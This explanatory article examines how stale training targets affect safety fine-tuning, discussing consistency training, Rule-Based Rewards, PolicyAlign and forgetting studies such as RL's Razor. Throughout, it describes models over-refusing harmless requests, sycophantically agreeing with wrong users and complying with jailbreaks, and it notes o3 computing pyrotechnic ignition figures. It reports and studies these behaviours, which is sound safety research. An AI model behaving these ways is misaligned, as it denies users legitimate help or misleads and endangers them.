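# Stale training data in safety fine-tuning and the case for self-generated targets

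## Training targets in safety fine-tuning and the two ways they go stale

In safety fine-tuning, a developer teaches a language model which requests to refuse and how to word its answers to sensitive ones. The developer usually does this by training the model on example prompts, each paired with the response it should learn to give. Developers often reuse existing responses, such as refusals from an earlier model, to train its successor. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, copied this practice in an experiment at Google DeepMind. They collected Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses to harmful requests and trained the next generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to reproduce them.

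Reusing old responses saves developers from having to generate and check new ones. But along with the decision to refuse, old responses preserve the developer's rules at the time, down to the tone of a refusal, and the abilities of the model that wrote them, either of which can become outdated. Irpan and colleagues propose letting the model in training write its own responses, an idea that researchers have tried in several forms since 2021.

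### What a model learns from an example

Training on examples of this kind goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The response in each example is the training target. A computer handles it as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each target token in turn. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

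loss = − Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the target. The logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole response, as *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, so a lower loss means a likelier target. Take a refusal of three tokens to which the model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole refusal has a probability of 0.36, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02.

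Fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which models learn from raw text. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss during fine-tuning. The model therefore learns to produce responses but not to predict what users will ask.

The loss does not distinguish the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. It counts the tokens of an apology, a stock phrase or a faulty reasoning step in the same way as those of the refusal itself. Tokens to which the model assigns a low probability add the most. If the old file opens its refusals with a word to which the new model gives a probability of 0.001, that one token adds 6.9 to the loss, nearly seven times as much as the whole three-token refusal above. Much of what a model learns from another model's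 refusals may therefore be the other model's style.

Old refusals can also contradict newer ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) combined WildJailbreak, its large set of safety examples, with Tulu2Mix, an existing collection of general instruction data. It first used a keyword filter to remove Tulu2Mix replies with phrases such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal", because the mixture would otherwise have taught the model to refuse in self-contradictory ways. About 300,000 Tulu2Mix examples remained.

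### Where targets come from

Training targets come from sources that differ in how similar they are to the model being trained. Human writers are the least similar. According to Lambert, human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large model-written datasets have since overtaken them on most tasks. Older models are somewhat closer, as Gemini 2.0 Flash is to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models are closer still, whether they are stronger than the model being trained or simply different from it. For instance, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Retaining by Doing*.

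A frozen copy of the model, with the weights it had before fine-tuning, is closer still. Chen and colleagues also trained on answers from such a copy, after removing the incorrect ones. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, the frozen copy answers a clean prompt, and the model learns to give the same answer to a wrapped prompt. A wrapped prompt is the same request with an added cue, such as the user's opinion or a jailbreak (a framing meant to get round the model's refusals). *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, combines self-generated answers with a clean-up of older data. Its general instruction data contain no replies that open with a refusal. For the safety prompts, the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, plus one refusal that a system instruction makes it give.

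The closest source is the model itself at the current training step. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model writes new responses to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy reads the clean prompt and scores each token of those responses, so the method needs no stored answers.

This order is rough. An older model from the same family may well write more like its successor than a stronger model from another company does. Irpan and colleagues ask whether two models that do equally well on benchmarks could be trained on each other's targets without harm, or whether style matters too, but they leave the question open.

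Researchers usually divide training into on-policy and off-policy. A policy here is the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer's rules for how the model should respond are its response guidelines, not its policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) defines training as on-policy when it uses responses that the current policy has just produced, and off-policy when the responses come from anywhere else. Off-policy data can come from people, older models or other current models. It can also come from the frozen copy of the model once the first update makes the model differ from that copy, so a model can train only on self-generated responses and still be training off-policy.

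Unlike on-policy data, off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour that it would not yet reliably produce by itself, as the survey points out. For example, a model that readily helps with harmful requests will seldom generate a good refusal to learn from.

### Specification staleness and capability staleness

Irpan and colleagues named the two ways stored targets go out of date. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes the response guidelines, so the dataset trains the model on rules that no longer apply. Capability staleness occurs when the responses come from an older, less capable model, and their lower quality can degrade the abilities of the model trained on them. Because the two have different causes, a dataset can suffer from one without the other.

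Suppose a developer samples ten thousand refusals from its newest model in March, all deferential in tone, and decides in April that the model should be straightforward even when it refuses. The refusals come from the same model the developer is about to train, so training on them doesn't risk lowering its abilities to those of a weaker model. But it would train the model to use the wrong tone. In a post about their paper, Irpan and colleagues list the choice between deferential and straightforward refusals among the decisions that a static dataset freezes.

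*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem at Anthropic. The company's crowdworkers had at one time rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the researchers later told workers to prefer replies that engage and explain the objection. But the researchers still used the older comparisons to train the preference model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning, and they thought these comparisons had probably led it to reward evasion. Although these data were judgements between replies rather than targets for SFT, they went stale because the instructions had changed, not because of a weaker model.

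Capability staleness can occur on its own, as in training against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The guideline, to give the correct answer whatever the user suggests, might stay the same for years. A target from a weak 2023 model may follow that guideline exactly and pick the right option, but with clumsier reasoning than what the new model would write unprompted.

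Real datasets tend to combine capability staleness and specification staleness. In their sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues reused answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they describe as stale in both senses because the model was older and weaker and its answers no longer met current priorities and standards. Training on these answers clearly damaged the newer models, but such a comparison cannot separate the effects of the two causes. The researchers ran their tests with capability staleness in mind. They argue from the design of the method that fresh targets cure specification staleness, because targets written by the current model will follow whatever guidelines its other training has given it. This argument holds only if that other training is up to date.

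### KL divergence

Much of the work on self-generated targets turns on how far training moves a model from where it began, or how far a model lies from the source of its targets. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p for the distribution of responses at the source and q for the distribution of the model in training. There are two directions:

forward KL(p‖q) = Σ p(response) · log [p(response) / q(response)]

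reverse KL(q‖p) = Σ q(response) · log [q(response) / p(response)]

Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive when they do not, but the two numbers generally differ. Imagine a harmful request with only two possible responses, a curt refusal and a refusal with an explanation. The source gives each half the time. The model gives the curt one 99% of the time and explains itself in the remaining 1%. Then

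forward KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

reverse KL = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

Forward KL averages over the source's responses, so it penalises a model for leaving out what the source does. Here, half of the source's responses are explanations, which the model almost never gives. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses, so it penalises the model for doing what the source does not. Nearly all of the model's responses are curt refusals, which the source also gives often. If the source were curt 99% of the time and the model were evenly split, the two figures would swap.

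Chen and colleagues link the two directions of KL to two kinds of training. The average SFT loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the source, a measure of how varied its responses are. Training cannot change that entropy, so minimising the SFT loss minimises forward KL. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model amounts to minimising reverse KL to the optimal policy under that reward and penalty. Han and colleagues also use reverse KL, computed at each token between the model given the wrapped prompt and a frozen copy of it given the clean prompt.

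On-policy methods often use reverse KL, which makes the effects of the two easy to confuse. Two studies of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities, separated these effects by testing both KL directions with both on-policy and off-policy data. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that KL direction had the larger effect on the entropy of the student's output. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of where the responses came from. On-policy sampling also raised entropy, but two to three times less. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that on-policy data consistently improved performance on harder tasks under both KL directions, whereas forward KL gave better coverage of correct answers on tasks like those in training. Neither result concerns refusals. Still, when an on-policy method beats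 SFT on stored answers, both the source of the responses and the KL direction have usually changed.

### How the experiments measure safety, over-refusal and ability

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and quite useless, so experiments on safety training need at least three kinds of score.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts that get a harmful answer; lower is better |
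| XSTest | Refusals of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process; 200 unsafe prompts serve as a contrast |
| WildJailbreak, benign prompts | Refusals of harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak |
| MMLU | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| MATH-500 | Accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems |
| GPQA-Diamond | Accuracy on graduate-level science questions |
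| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |

XSTest and the benign half of WildJailbreak measure over-refusal. The benchmarks in the last four rows measure ability. Researchers call a drop in these ability scores after safety training the safety tax.

Safety and over-refusal scores depend on a judge, usually another language model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models being tested. When the researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, deliberately choosing hard cases, they agreed with the judge on 91% of verdicts about harmful answers and 79% of verdicts about refusals of benign requests. Searching for typical refusal phrases would take less compute, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that pattern matching undercounts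 fine-tuned models' refusals by an amount that depends on their style. That would be a serious flaw in any comparison of old and new refusals, which differ in style almost by definition.

Test sets can also be small. Irpan and colleagues measured over-refusal on 86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so a single reply changes the XSTest score by more than a percentage point. These tests measure only whether the model answered, so a poor answer to a harmless question counts as a success.

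### Early self-generated targets

The idea of a model teaching itself predates discussion of stale training data. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation at Anthropic. They gave a language model a 4,600-word prompt of example conversations, recorded its token probabilities on existing text, and trained models to match them without the prompt, using forward KL as the loss. The recorded probabilities all came from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, so only that model learned from itself. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) defined the teacher and student as models that start out identical and differ only in their inputs. In the critique-and-revise stage of Constitutional AI (2022), a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help hacking a neighbour's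 wifi, then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, rather than the helpful model that wrote them. One of their reasons for using the method was that changing the objective would no longer require new human feedback labels.

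## How fixed datasets enforce outdated response guidelines

A stored target records what someone thought the right response to a request was under the rules of the day. Suppose a company used to have its model refuse all questions about mixing cleaning products. It now prefers a safe partial answer, which warns people which products give off toxic gas together but gives no quantities. The company's dataset holds 4,000 targets for such questions, of which 3,000 are flat refusals from before the change and 1,000 are partial answers from after it. If the model refuses with probability q and otherwise gives a partial answer, then

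loss = − 3,000 · ln q − 1,000 · ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where 3,000/q = 1,000/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.75. Training therefore pushes the model towards refusing 75% of the time, the share of refusals in the dataset.

The formula doesn't account for when each target was written, so training on the dataset can also undo a change that the company has already made. A model that refuses only 5% of these questions has an average loss of 2.26 per target, against 0.56 for one that refuses 75% of them, so training will move it back towards refusal. Adding new examples is a slow remedy, because with the old refusals still in place, the company would need 57,000 partial answers to bring the refusal rate with the lowest loss down to 5%. Deleting the 3,000 refusals would work immediately, if someone can find them.

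The 75% figure applies only if the old and new targets answer the same sort of question and the model samples its responses at random. If the older questions differ in topic or phrasing, the model can lower its loss further by nearly always refusing questions that resemble them. Some systems always pick the most likely next token instead of sampling, and a model that starts a refusal with probability 0.75 would then refuse every time.

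### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their guidelines

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that OpenAI's guidelines keep changing because models become more capable and people use them differently. Their own ideal response to some kinds of disallowed request was a brief apology and a statement that the model could not comply, without further detail, but OpenAI moved away from that style in 2025.

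OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the older approach as a choice between complying fully and refusing, depending on how harmful the request looked. This worked poorly for dual-use questions, where the same facts can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to comply or refuse, treated the request as innocent and calculated the figures. GPT-5 was trained to give safe completions, the most helpful responses that stay within the safety rules. It withheld the figures, explained why, pointed to fireworks standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

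Data from before this change could teach a model two opposite mistakes. Flat refusals would teach it to withhold even the safe part of an answer, while full answers to requests that once looked innocent would teach it to give details that OpenAI now wants it to hold back. The full answers are probably harder to clean up, since a developer looking for outdated safety data would naturally start with the refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the accompanying paper, reports that the new training made models safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of o3 with GPT-5, though those two models differ in much more than their refusals.

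OpenAI publishes its response guidelines in the Model Spec, first released in May 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision in February 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list several more. The company does not publish its safety datasets, so the last column of the table gives mistakes that targets from before each revision could plausibly contain.

| Revision | Change in the guidelines | What older targets could teach wrongly |
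|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More freedom to explore and debate ideas | Refusing to discuss a contentious view |
| September 2025 | Safe completion becomes the refusal style; agents should limit and disclose side effects | Refusing without explanation; hiding an irreversible action |
| October 2025 | Self-harm guidance now covers delusions and mania; a new section supports users' ties to other people | Agreeing with a delusion to be kind; encouraging emotional reliance on the model |
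| December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Treating a teenager like an adult in violent role-play |
| August 2026 | Clearer advice on false premises; guidance for models from before the reasoning era goes | Answering as though a false premise were true |
| October 2026 | Five core values organise the document; most detailed style rules go | Using one house style for everybody |

In the latest revision, OpenAI retired most of its style rules because it wants the style of a response to suit each user's language, culture and preferences, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A stored response has only one style, so a dataset would need several versions of the same response, each paired with information about the user, to teach a model to adapt.

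Some old targets can remain correct after a revision. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. Refusals of the most dangerous requests may therefore still be correct in substance. Other cases take judgement. The revision dropped sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI classed this as removing style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that these are more than matters of style. Whether a warm, inquisitive response from 2025 is now out of date depends on who is right, which a keyword search can't determine.

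Anthropic has changed the form of its guidelines as well as their content. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the company published the first constitution for its AI model Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026, partly because Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to new situations. The first constitution was essentially a list of principles, while the new one explains the reasons for them and keeps rigid rules only for a few absolute prohibitions.

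The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* gives Anthropic's example of a narrow rule that can backfire, which is to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Targets that follow this rule would teach a model to send someone to a therapist after an ordinary bad day. Anthropic also thinks a model trained this way might come to behave as though ticking boxes mattered more than helping people. If so, outdated targets on one topic could also affect responses on others, and deleting those targets would not fix a model already trained on them.

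According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data and to rank responses. The company can therefore generate new data from a revised constitution, but any data it kept from the old version would still reflect the old principles.

### Rule-Based Rewards

Developers can update a model's behaviour without rewriting thousands of responses if they keep the guidelines separate from the data. Mu and colleagues did this in 2024 with Rule-Based Rewards, a method OpenAI developed for GPT-4. In one of their earlier experiments, vague labelling instructions had led some annotators to favour responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to people elsewhere. Correcting such a preference can be expensive because it often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

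The researchers first divided the guidelines into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology or judgemental language. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules then rank combinations of propositions. When the model should refuse, for example, a refusal without judgemental language ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above compliance. During reinforcement learning, each response receives

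total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where each φᵢ is a probability based on the grader's output, either for a single proposition or for a whole rank such as "ideal". The researchers fit the weights wᵢ to synthetic responses whose correct ranking they know from the rules.

If OpenAI decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, the researchers can change the ranking rule, refit the weights and train the model again. They labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and most of those labels would still be correct, because they record whether a response contains an apology, not whether the company wants one. But a stored target response that opens with an apology would become a bad example.

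The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. But a baseline trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so much of the advantage over human feedback came from avoiding the excessive caution that the human data had introduced. The method also needs a capable grader, since average accuracy on the hand-labelled propositions was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest. And someone has to write the guidelines as propositions, which is easier for a rule about apologies than for a judgement about how much detail is safe.

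### Training on the written guidelines

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, uses the text of the guidelines more directly. A model receives a prompt and the relevant guidelines, reasons about how they apply and writes an answer. Another model, also given the guidelines, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers with the guidelines removed from the prompt, so the model learns to recall them by itself. OpenAI follows this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the guidelines. Safe-completion training also includes SFT in which the model reasons over written guidelines.

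When a model generates the training examples from the guidelines, people don't have to write new responses after each revision. The saved examples still go stale, perhaps more obviously than ordinary refusals, because their reasoning may cite a rule that no longer exists. The developer has to generate them again from the revised guidelines.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids saving responses. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, wanted to train a model on new rules before anyone had collected examples. They cite OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose rapid spread led Chinese authorities to issue urgent security advice in March 2026, when there was still little training data on the risks. Their method uses three steps to train a model on a safety policy, their term for a set of written guidelines.

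1. A strong language model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the guidelines and writes harmful requests that would violate them, varying the type of violation, its severity and the wording.
2. The model in training answers each request without the guidelines, while a copy of it answers with the guidelines in its prompt. Requests on which the guidelines make the most difference go into the training set.
3. The model writes new responses without seeing the guidelines. The copy that does see them supplies its own probabilities for each next token, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two.

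The score in the second step is

s = average log p(own answer) − average log p(guided answer),

where both averages run over tokens and both probabilities come from the model without the guidelines. If that model typically gives the tokens of its own answer a probability of 0.6 and those of the guided answer 0.1, the score is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.79. A score near zero means that the model already finds the guided answer about as natural as its own, so there is little left to teach. This filter had a large effect. With the same training budget, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model resisted 87.6% of WildJailbreak attacks after training on filtered requests and 74.1% after training on randomly chosen ones.

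Wu and colleagues trained three models for general safety, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Training took only 50 steps, with 128 responses in each. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Attack success rate, mean of four tests | Safe XSTest prompts answered in full | Ability, mean of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
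| Guidelines in the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT on another model's safe responses | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a guideline-based reward | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than SFT, and on WildJailbreak SFT had the lower attack success rate for two of the three models. PolicyAlign had clearer advantages in over-refusal and ability. Both methods used training material from the same current guidelines, so these differences must come from something other than outdated rules, such as who wrote the responses or the direction of the KL divergence. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on new guidelines without a set of example responses, but it does not measure the harm from outdated guidelines.

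The method also worked on specialist guidelines for law, finance and medicine. On one financial test, the average harmfulness of the model's responses, which a judge rated from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 2.21. That average is still well above the minimum, so some responses remained at least partly harmful. The trained model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial questions, compared with 85.6% after SFT.

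PolicyAlign seems better suited to tightening rules than to relaxing them. Its first step generates requests that violate the new guidelines. After a revision that relaxes rules, like OpenAI's in February 2025, the developer would need requests that the old guidelines prohibited answering and the new ones allow, which the procedure doesn't generate. Wu and colleagues also assume that the guidelines are clear, and leave both conflicts between guidelines and successive revisions of them to future work.

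### Do self-generated targets stay current by design?

A model's own answers are only as current as the rest of its training, so self-generated targets can also be outdated, although Irpan and colleagues expect consistency training to solve specification staleness "by design". If the company in the earlier example, whose model refuses 75% of questions about cleaning products, asks the model 4,000 such questions and saves the answers, about 3,000 will be flat refusals. The loss on these new targets will again be lowest at a refusal rate of 75%. If the company has changed its guidelines but not yet retrained the model, the new targets will still follow the old guidelines.

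Self-generated targets are useful only if the company generates them after updating the model by some other means. Suppose that new training has reduced the refusal rate to 5%. Fresh answers to clean prompts will then contain about 5% refusals, and training on them will spread the new behaviour to wrapped prompts. Training on the old dataset would push the refusal rate back towards 75%. Irpan and colleagues note that a developer who changes the desired behaviour does not also have to update separate datasets for sycophancy and jailbreaks.

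Even then, an outdated rule can remain in the filter that selects the targets. For their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful prompts that the model refused in their clean form and answered in their jailbroken form. This filter makes sense when the right response is a refusal. If the guidelines now call for a safe partial answer, the filter's judge may class that answer as compliance and discard the example, leaving only flat refusals in the training set. The developer would have to revise the judge's instructions along with the guidelines.

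Developers acknowledge a gap between their guidelines and their models' behaviour. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it said its models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Targets sampled from those models the next day would have had the same shortcomings. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, although the company aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

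Irpan and colleagues did not run an experiment in which the guidelines changed. A direct test would retrain a model from one set of guidelines to a revised set, then compare consistency training on fresh answers with SFT on answers saved before the revision. It would measure how often each resulting model followed the revised guidelines, including on requests that the old guidelines required it to refuse and the new ones allow it to answer. Scores for attack success and over-refusal could fail to show the difference, because a deferential refusal and a straightforward one count the same.

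A developer who does not want to wait for retraining can put the new guidelines in the model's prompt while it writes the targets, then leave them out during fine-tuning. The quality of the targets is then limited by how well the model follows the guidelines. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model with guidelines in its prompt still gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the attacks in Fortress, a jailbreak benchmark. PolicyAlign reduced this to 15.4%, perhaps partly because the copy that sees the guidelines is a running average of the model in training and improves along with it. Saved answers do not improve during training, so the developer would have to check them against the new guidelines before using them as targets.

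## Why learning from another model's responses can erode capabilities

Capability staleness, the loss of ability from training on old targets, has two possible explanations. The old responses may be worse than those the new model would write, so the model learns to imitate weaker answers. Or they may just be different, so training pulls the model away from its own way of responding, however good the answers are.

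A developer can replace the old responses with a stronger model's if poor quality is the problem, but the new responses could do just as much damage if the problem is training a model on responses that differ from what it would write itself.

| Who wrote the targets | Expected effect if quality is the problem | Expected effect if difference is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An older, weaker model that writes much like the new one | Abilities fall towards the older model's | Little loss |
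| A stronger model that writes differently | Abilities hold steady or improve | Abilities fall, even in unrelated subjects |
| The model itself | Little change | Little loss |

A model that imitates clumsy refusals should mainly get worse at refusing. But if training shifts the whole model away from its own way of responding, its math scores may fall even though none of the targets contained math.

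### Correct answers from stronger models

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 19,000 mathematics answers from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, after removing the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average on three mathematics tests rose from 43.8% to 66.5%, but its average on three general tests, including MMLU and IFEval, fell from 84.8% to 81.6%. GLM4-9B gained 5.6 points in mathematics and lost 6.0 on the general tests. Training on correct answers improved the models' mathematics but did not protect their other abilities.

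The damage also seems to depend on how well the teacher suits the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from Qwen3-32B to train both a smaller Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Gemma got worse on a much broader range of tests, while on GPQA-Diamond the Qwen student beat models trained by reinforcement learning. Both students had the same teacher, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. But the Qwen student was a base model and Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so Gemma may also have had more capabilities to lose.

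Neither experiment rules out answer quality as a cause of the lost capabilities. Doing so would require comparing good and poor answers that are equally far from the student model's own style.

### How training on unlikely tokens affects unrelated skills

At each position in a response, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. An SFT step raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

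Suppose a model would start a refusal with "I" 99% of the time and with "Unfortunately" 0.1% of the time, but the stored refusal starts with "Unfortunately". Training pushes "Unfortunately" up with a strength of 0.999 and "I" down with a strength of 0.99. If the stored refusal had started with "I", training would have pushed "I" up with a strength of only 0.01.

Training changes how likely a model is to produce each word by changing its weights, and the model uses the same weights for every prompt. A change that makes "Unfortunately" more likely in refusals can therefore alter how the model handles an equation. One example changes the weights only slightly, but a thousand refusals with the same opening push them in much the same direction, and the changes add up. If the dataset contains no equations, the loss does not penalize the model for getting worse at mathematics.

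Diao and colleagues suspected that the most damaging tokens are what they call confident conflicts, where the model strongly favours one token but the target is another. "Unfortunately" above is a confident conflict. It would not be one if the model had spread its probability over hundreds of possible openings, because training would then have no strong preference to overturn. In a pilot experiment, the researchers excluded from the loss all tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of how undecided the model is about the next token). The decline in general abilities almost disappeared.

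A gentler version keeps every token but gives less weight to those where the model is confident. With this version, Qwen3-4B lost 1.0 point on the general tests instead of 4.6, with almost the same mathematics score. GLM4-9B still lost 3.9 points instead of 6.0, so confident conflicts may not account for all of the damage.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) used a simpler filter that ignores entropy. It dropped tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning the model gave them a probability below 40%. Dropping these tokens, which made up 20–24% of the total, brought forgetting close to zero. Dropping a similar share of the most likely tokens worked less well.

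Both results suggest that capabilities erode because the responses differ from what the student would write, rather than because they are poor, since the filters select tokens by how unlikely they are for the student and not by the quality of the answer. However, these filters would be risky in safety training. If a model readily helps with harmful requests, the first words of a refusal are also a confident conflict, so a filter that removes such conflicts would remove the tokens that teach the model to refuse.

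### RL's Razor

The most detailed study of this kind of forgetting, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

For RL on the language tasks, the researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each question, here 64, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The researchers added no penalty for moving away from the original model.

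SFT used mathematics solutions from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry solutions from GPT-4o. Both models were much stronger than the 3-billion-parameter student, and only solutions with the correct final answer were kept. If poor quality were the only danger, training on these solutions should have been safe.

Comparing a single pair of runs could be misleading, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. For each method, they kept the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and performance on six older benchmarks, which cover common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

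With RL, scores on older tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose, whereas with SFT the models improved on the new task only by losing older abilities. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep loss. When the researchers repeated the chemistry SFT runs on larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started from higher scores but still had to forget a good deal to reach high accuracy.

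The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one, KL(base‖tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data on the older abilities, so a developer can monitor it during training without knowing which skills are at risk.

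### ParityMNIST

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test called ParityMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network sees a digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different ways of answering are therefore equally accurate, just as many differently worded refusals can be equally good.

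The researchers first trained a small network on 500 of these digit images and 500 clothing images from another collection, FashionMNIST. For each digit, they picked the training label at random from the five correct ones. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

One SFT run trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. These labels are correct but arbitrary. The RL runs rewarded the network for any label of the right parity.

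To see why this matters, suppose the original network looks at a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Here are two ways it could end up being right 99.5% of the time:

| Network | Label 0 | Labels 2, 4, 6 and 8 (each) | Odd labels (each) | KL(base‖tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| After SFT with every even digit labelled 0 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.69 |
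| After spreading the gain over all even labels | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.001 | 0.56 |

The two tuned networks are equally accurate, but the KL divergence is more than six times as large for the one trained to answer 0. That network had to unlearn four correct answers as well as the wrong ones. RL would not train away those correct answers, because it rewards every even label the network already produces.

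Across about 500 runs each of RL and SFT, the network's forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). A different set of arbitrary labels, with even digits split between 0 and 4 and odd digits between 1 and 5, changed the trade-off between accuracy and forgetting but not the curve. In the language models, the fit was weaker (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

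Other measures predicted forgetting less well in ParityMNIST. The R² was between 0.34 and 0.58 for three measures of how far the weights had moved, and just over 0.5 for changes in the network's internal activations. Weights sometimes moved a long way without any forgetting, so the size of the weight change matters less than its effect on the model's responses. Individual training steps with a larger effect on KL also tended to point more directly towards worse performance on clothing.

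### Testing the target distribution against the algorithm

RL and SFT differ in several ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that KL is what matters. Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further tests in ParityMNIST.

The best possible labels for SFT come from what is called the oracle distribution. Among all ways of labelling the digits with perfect accuracy, it is the one closest to the original network. In the example above, removing the odd labels and scaling up the rest gives each even label a probability of 0.2. A network trained with SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot even less than one trained with RL.

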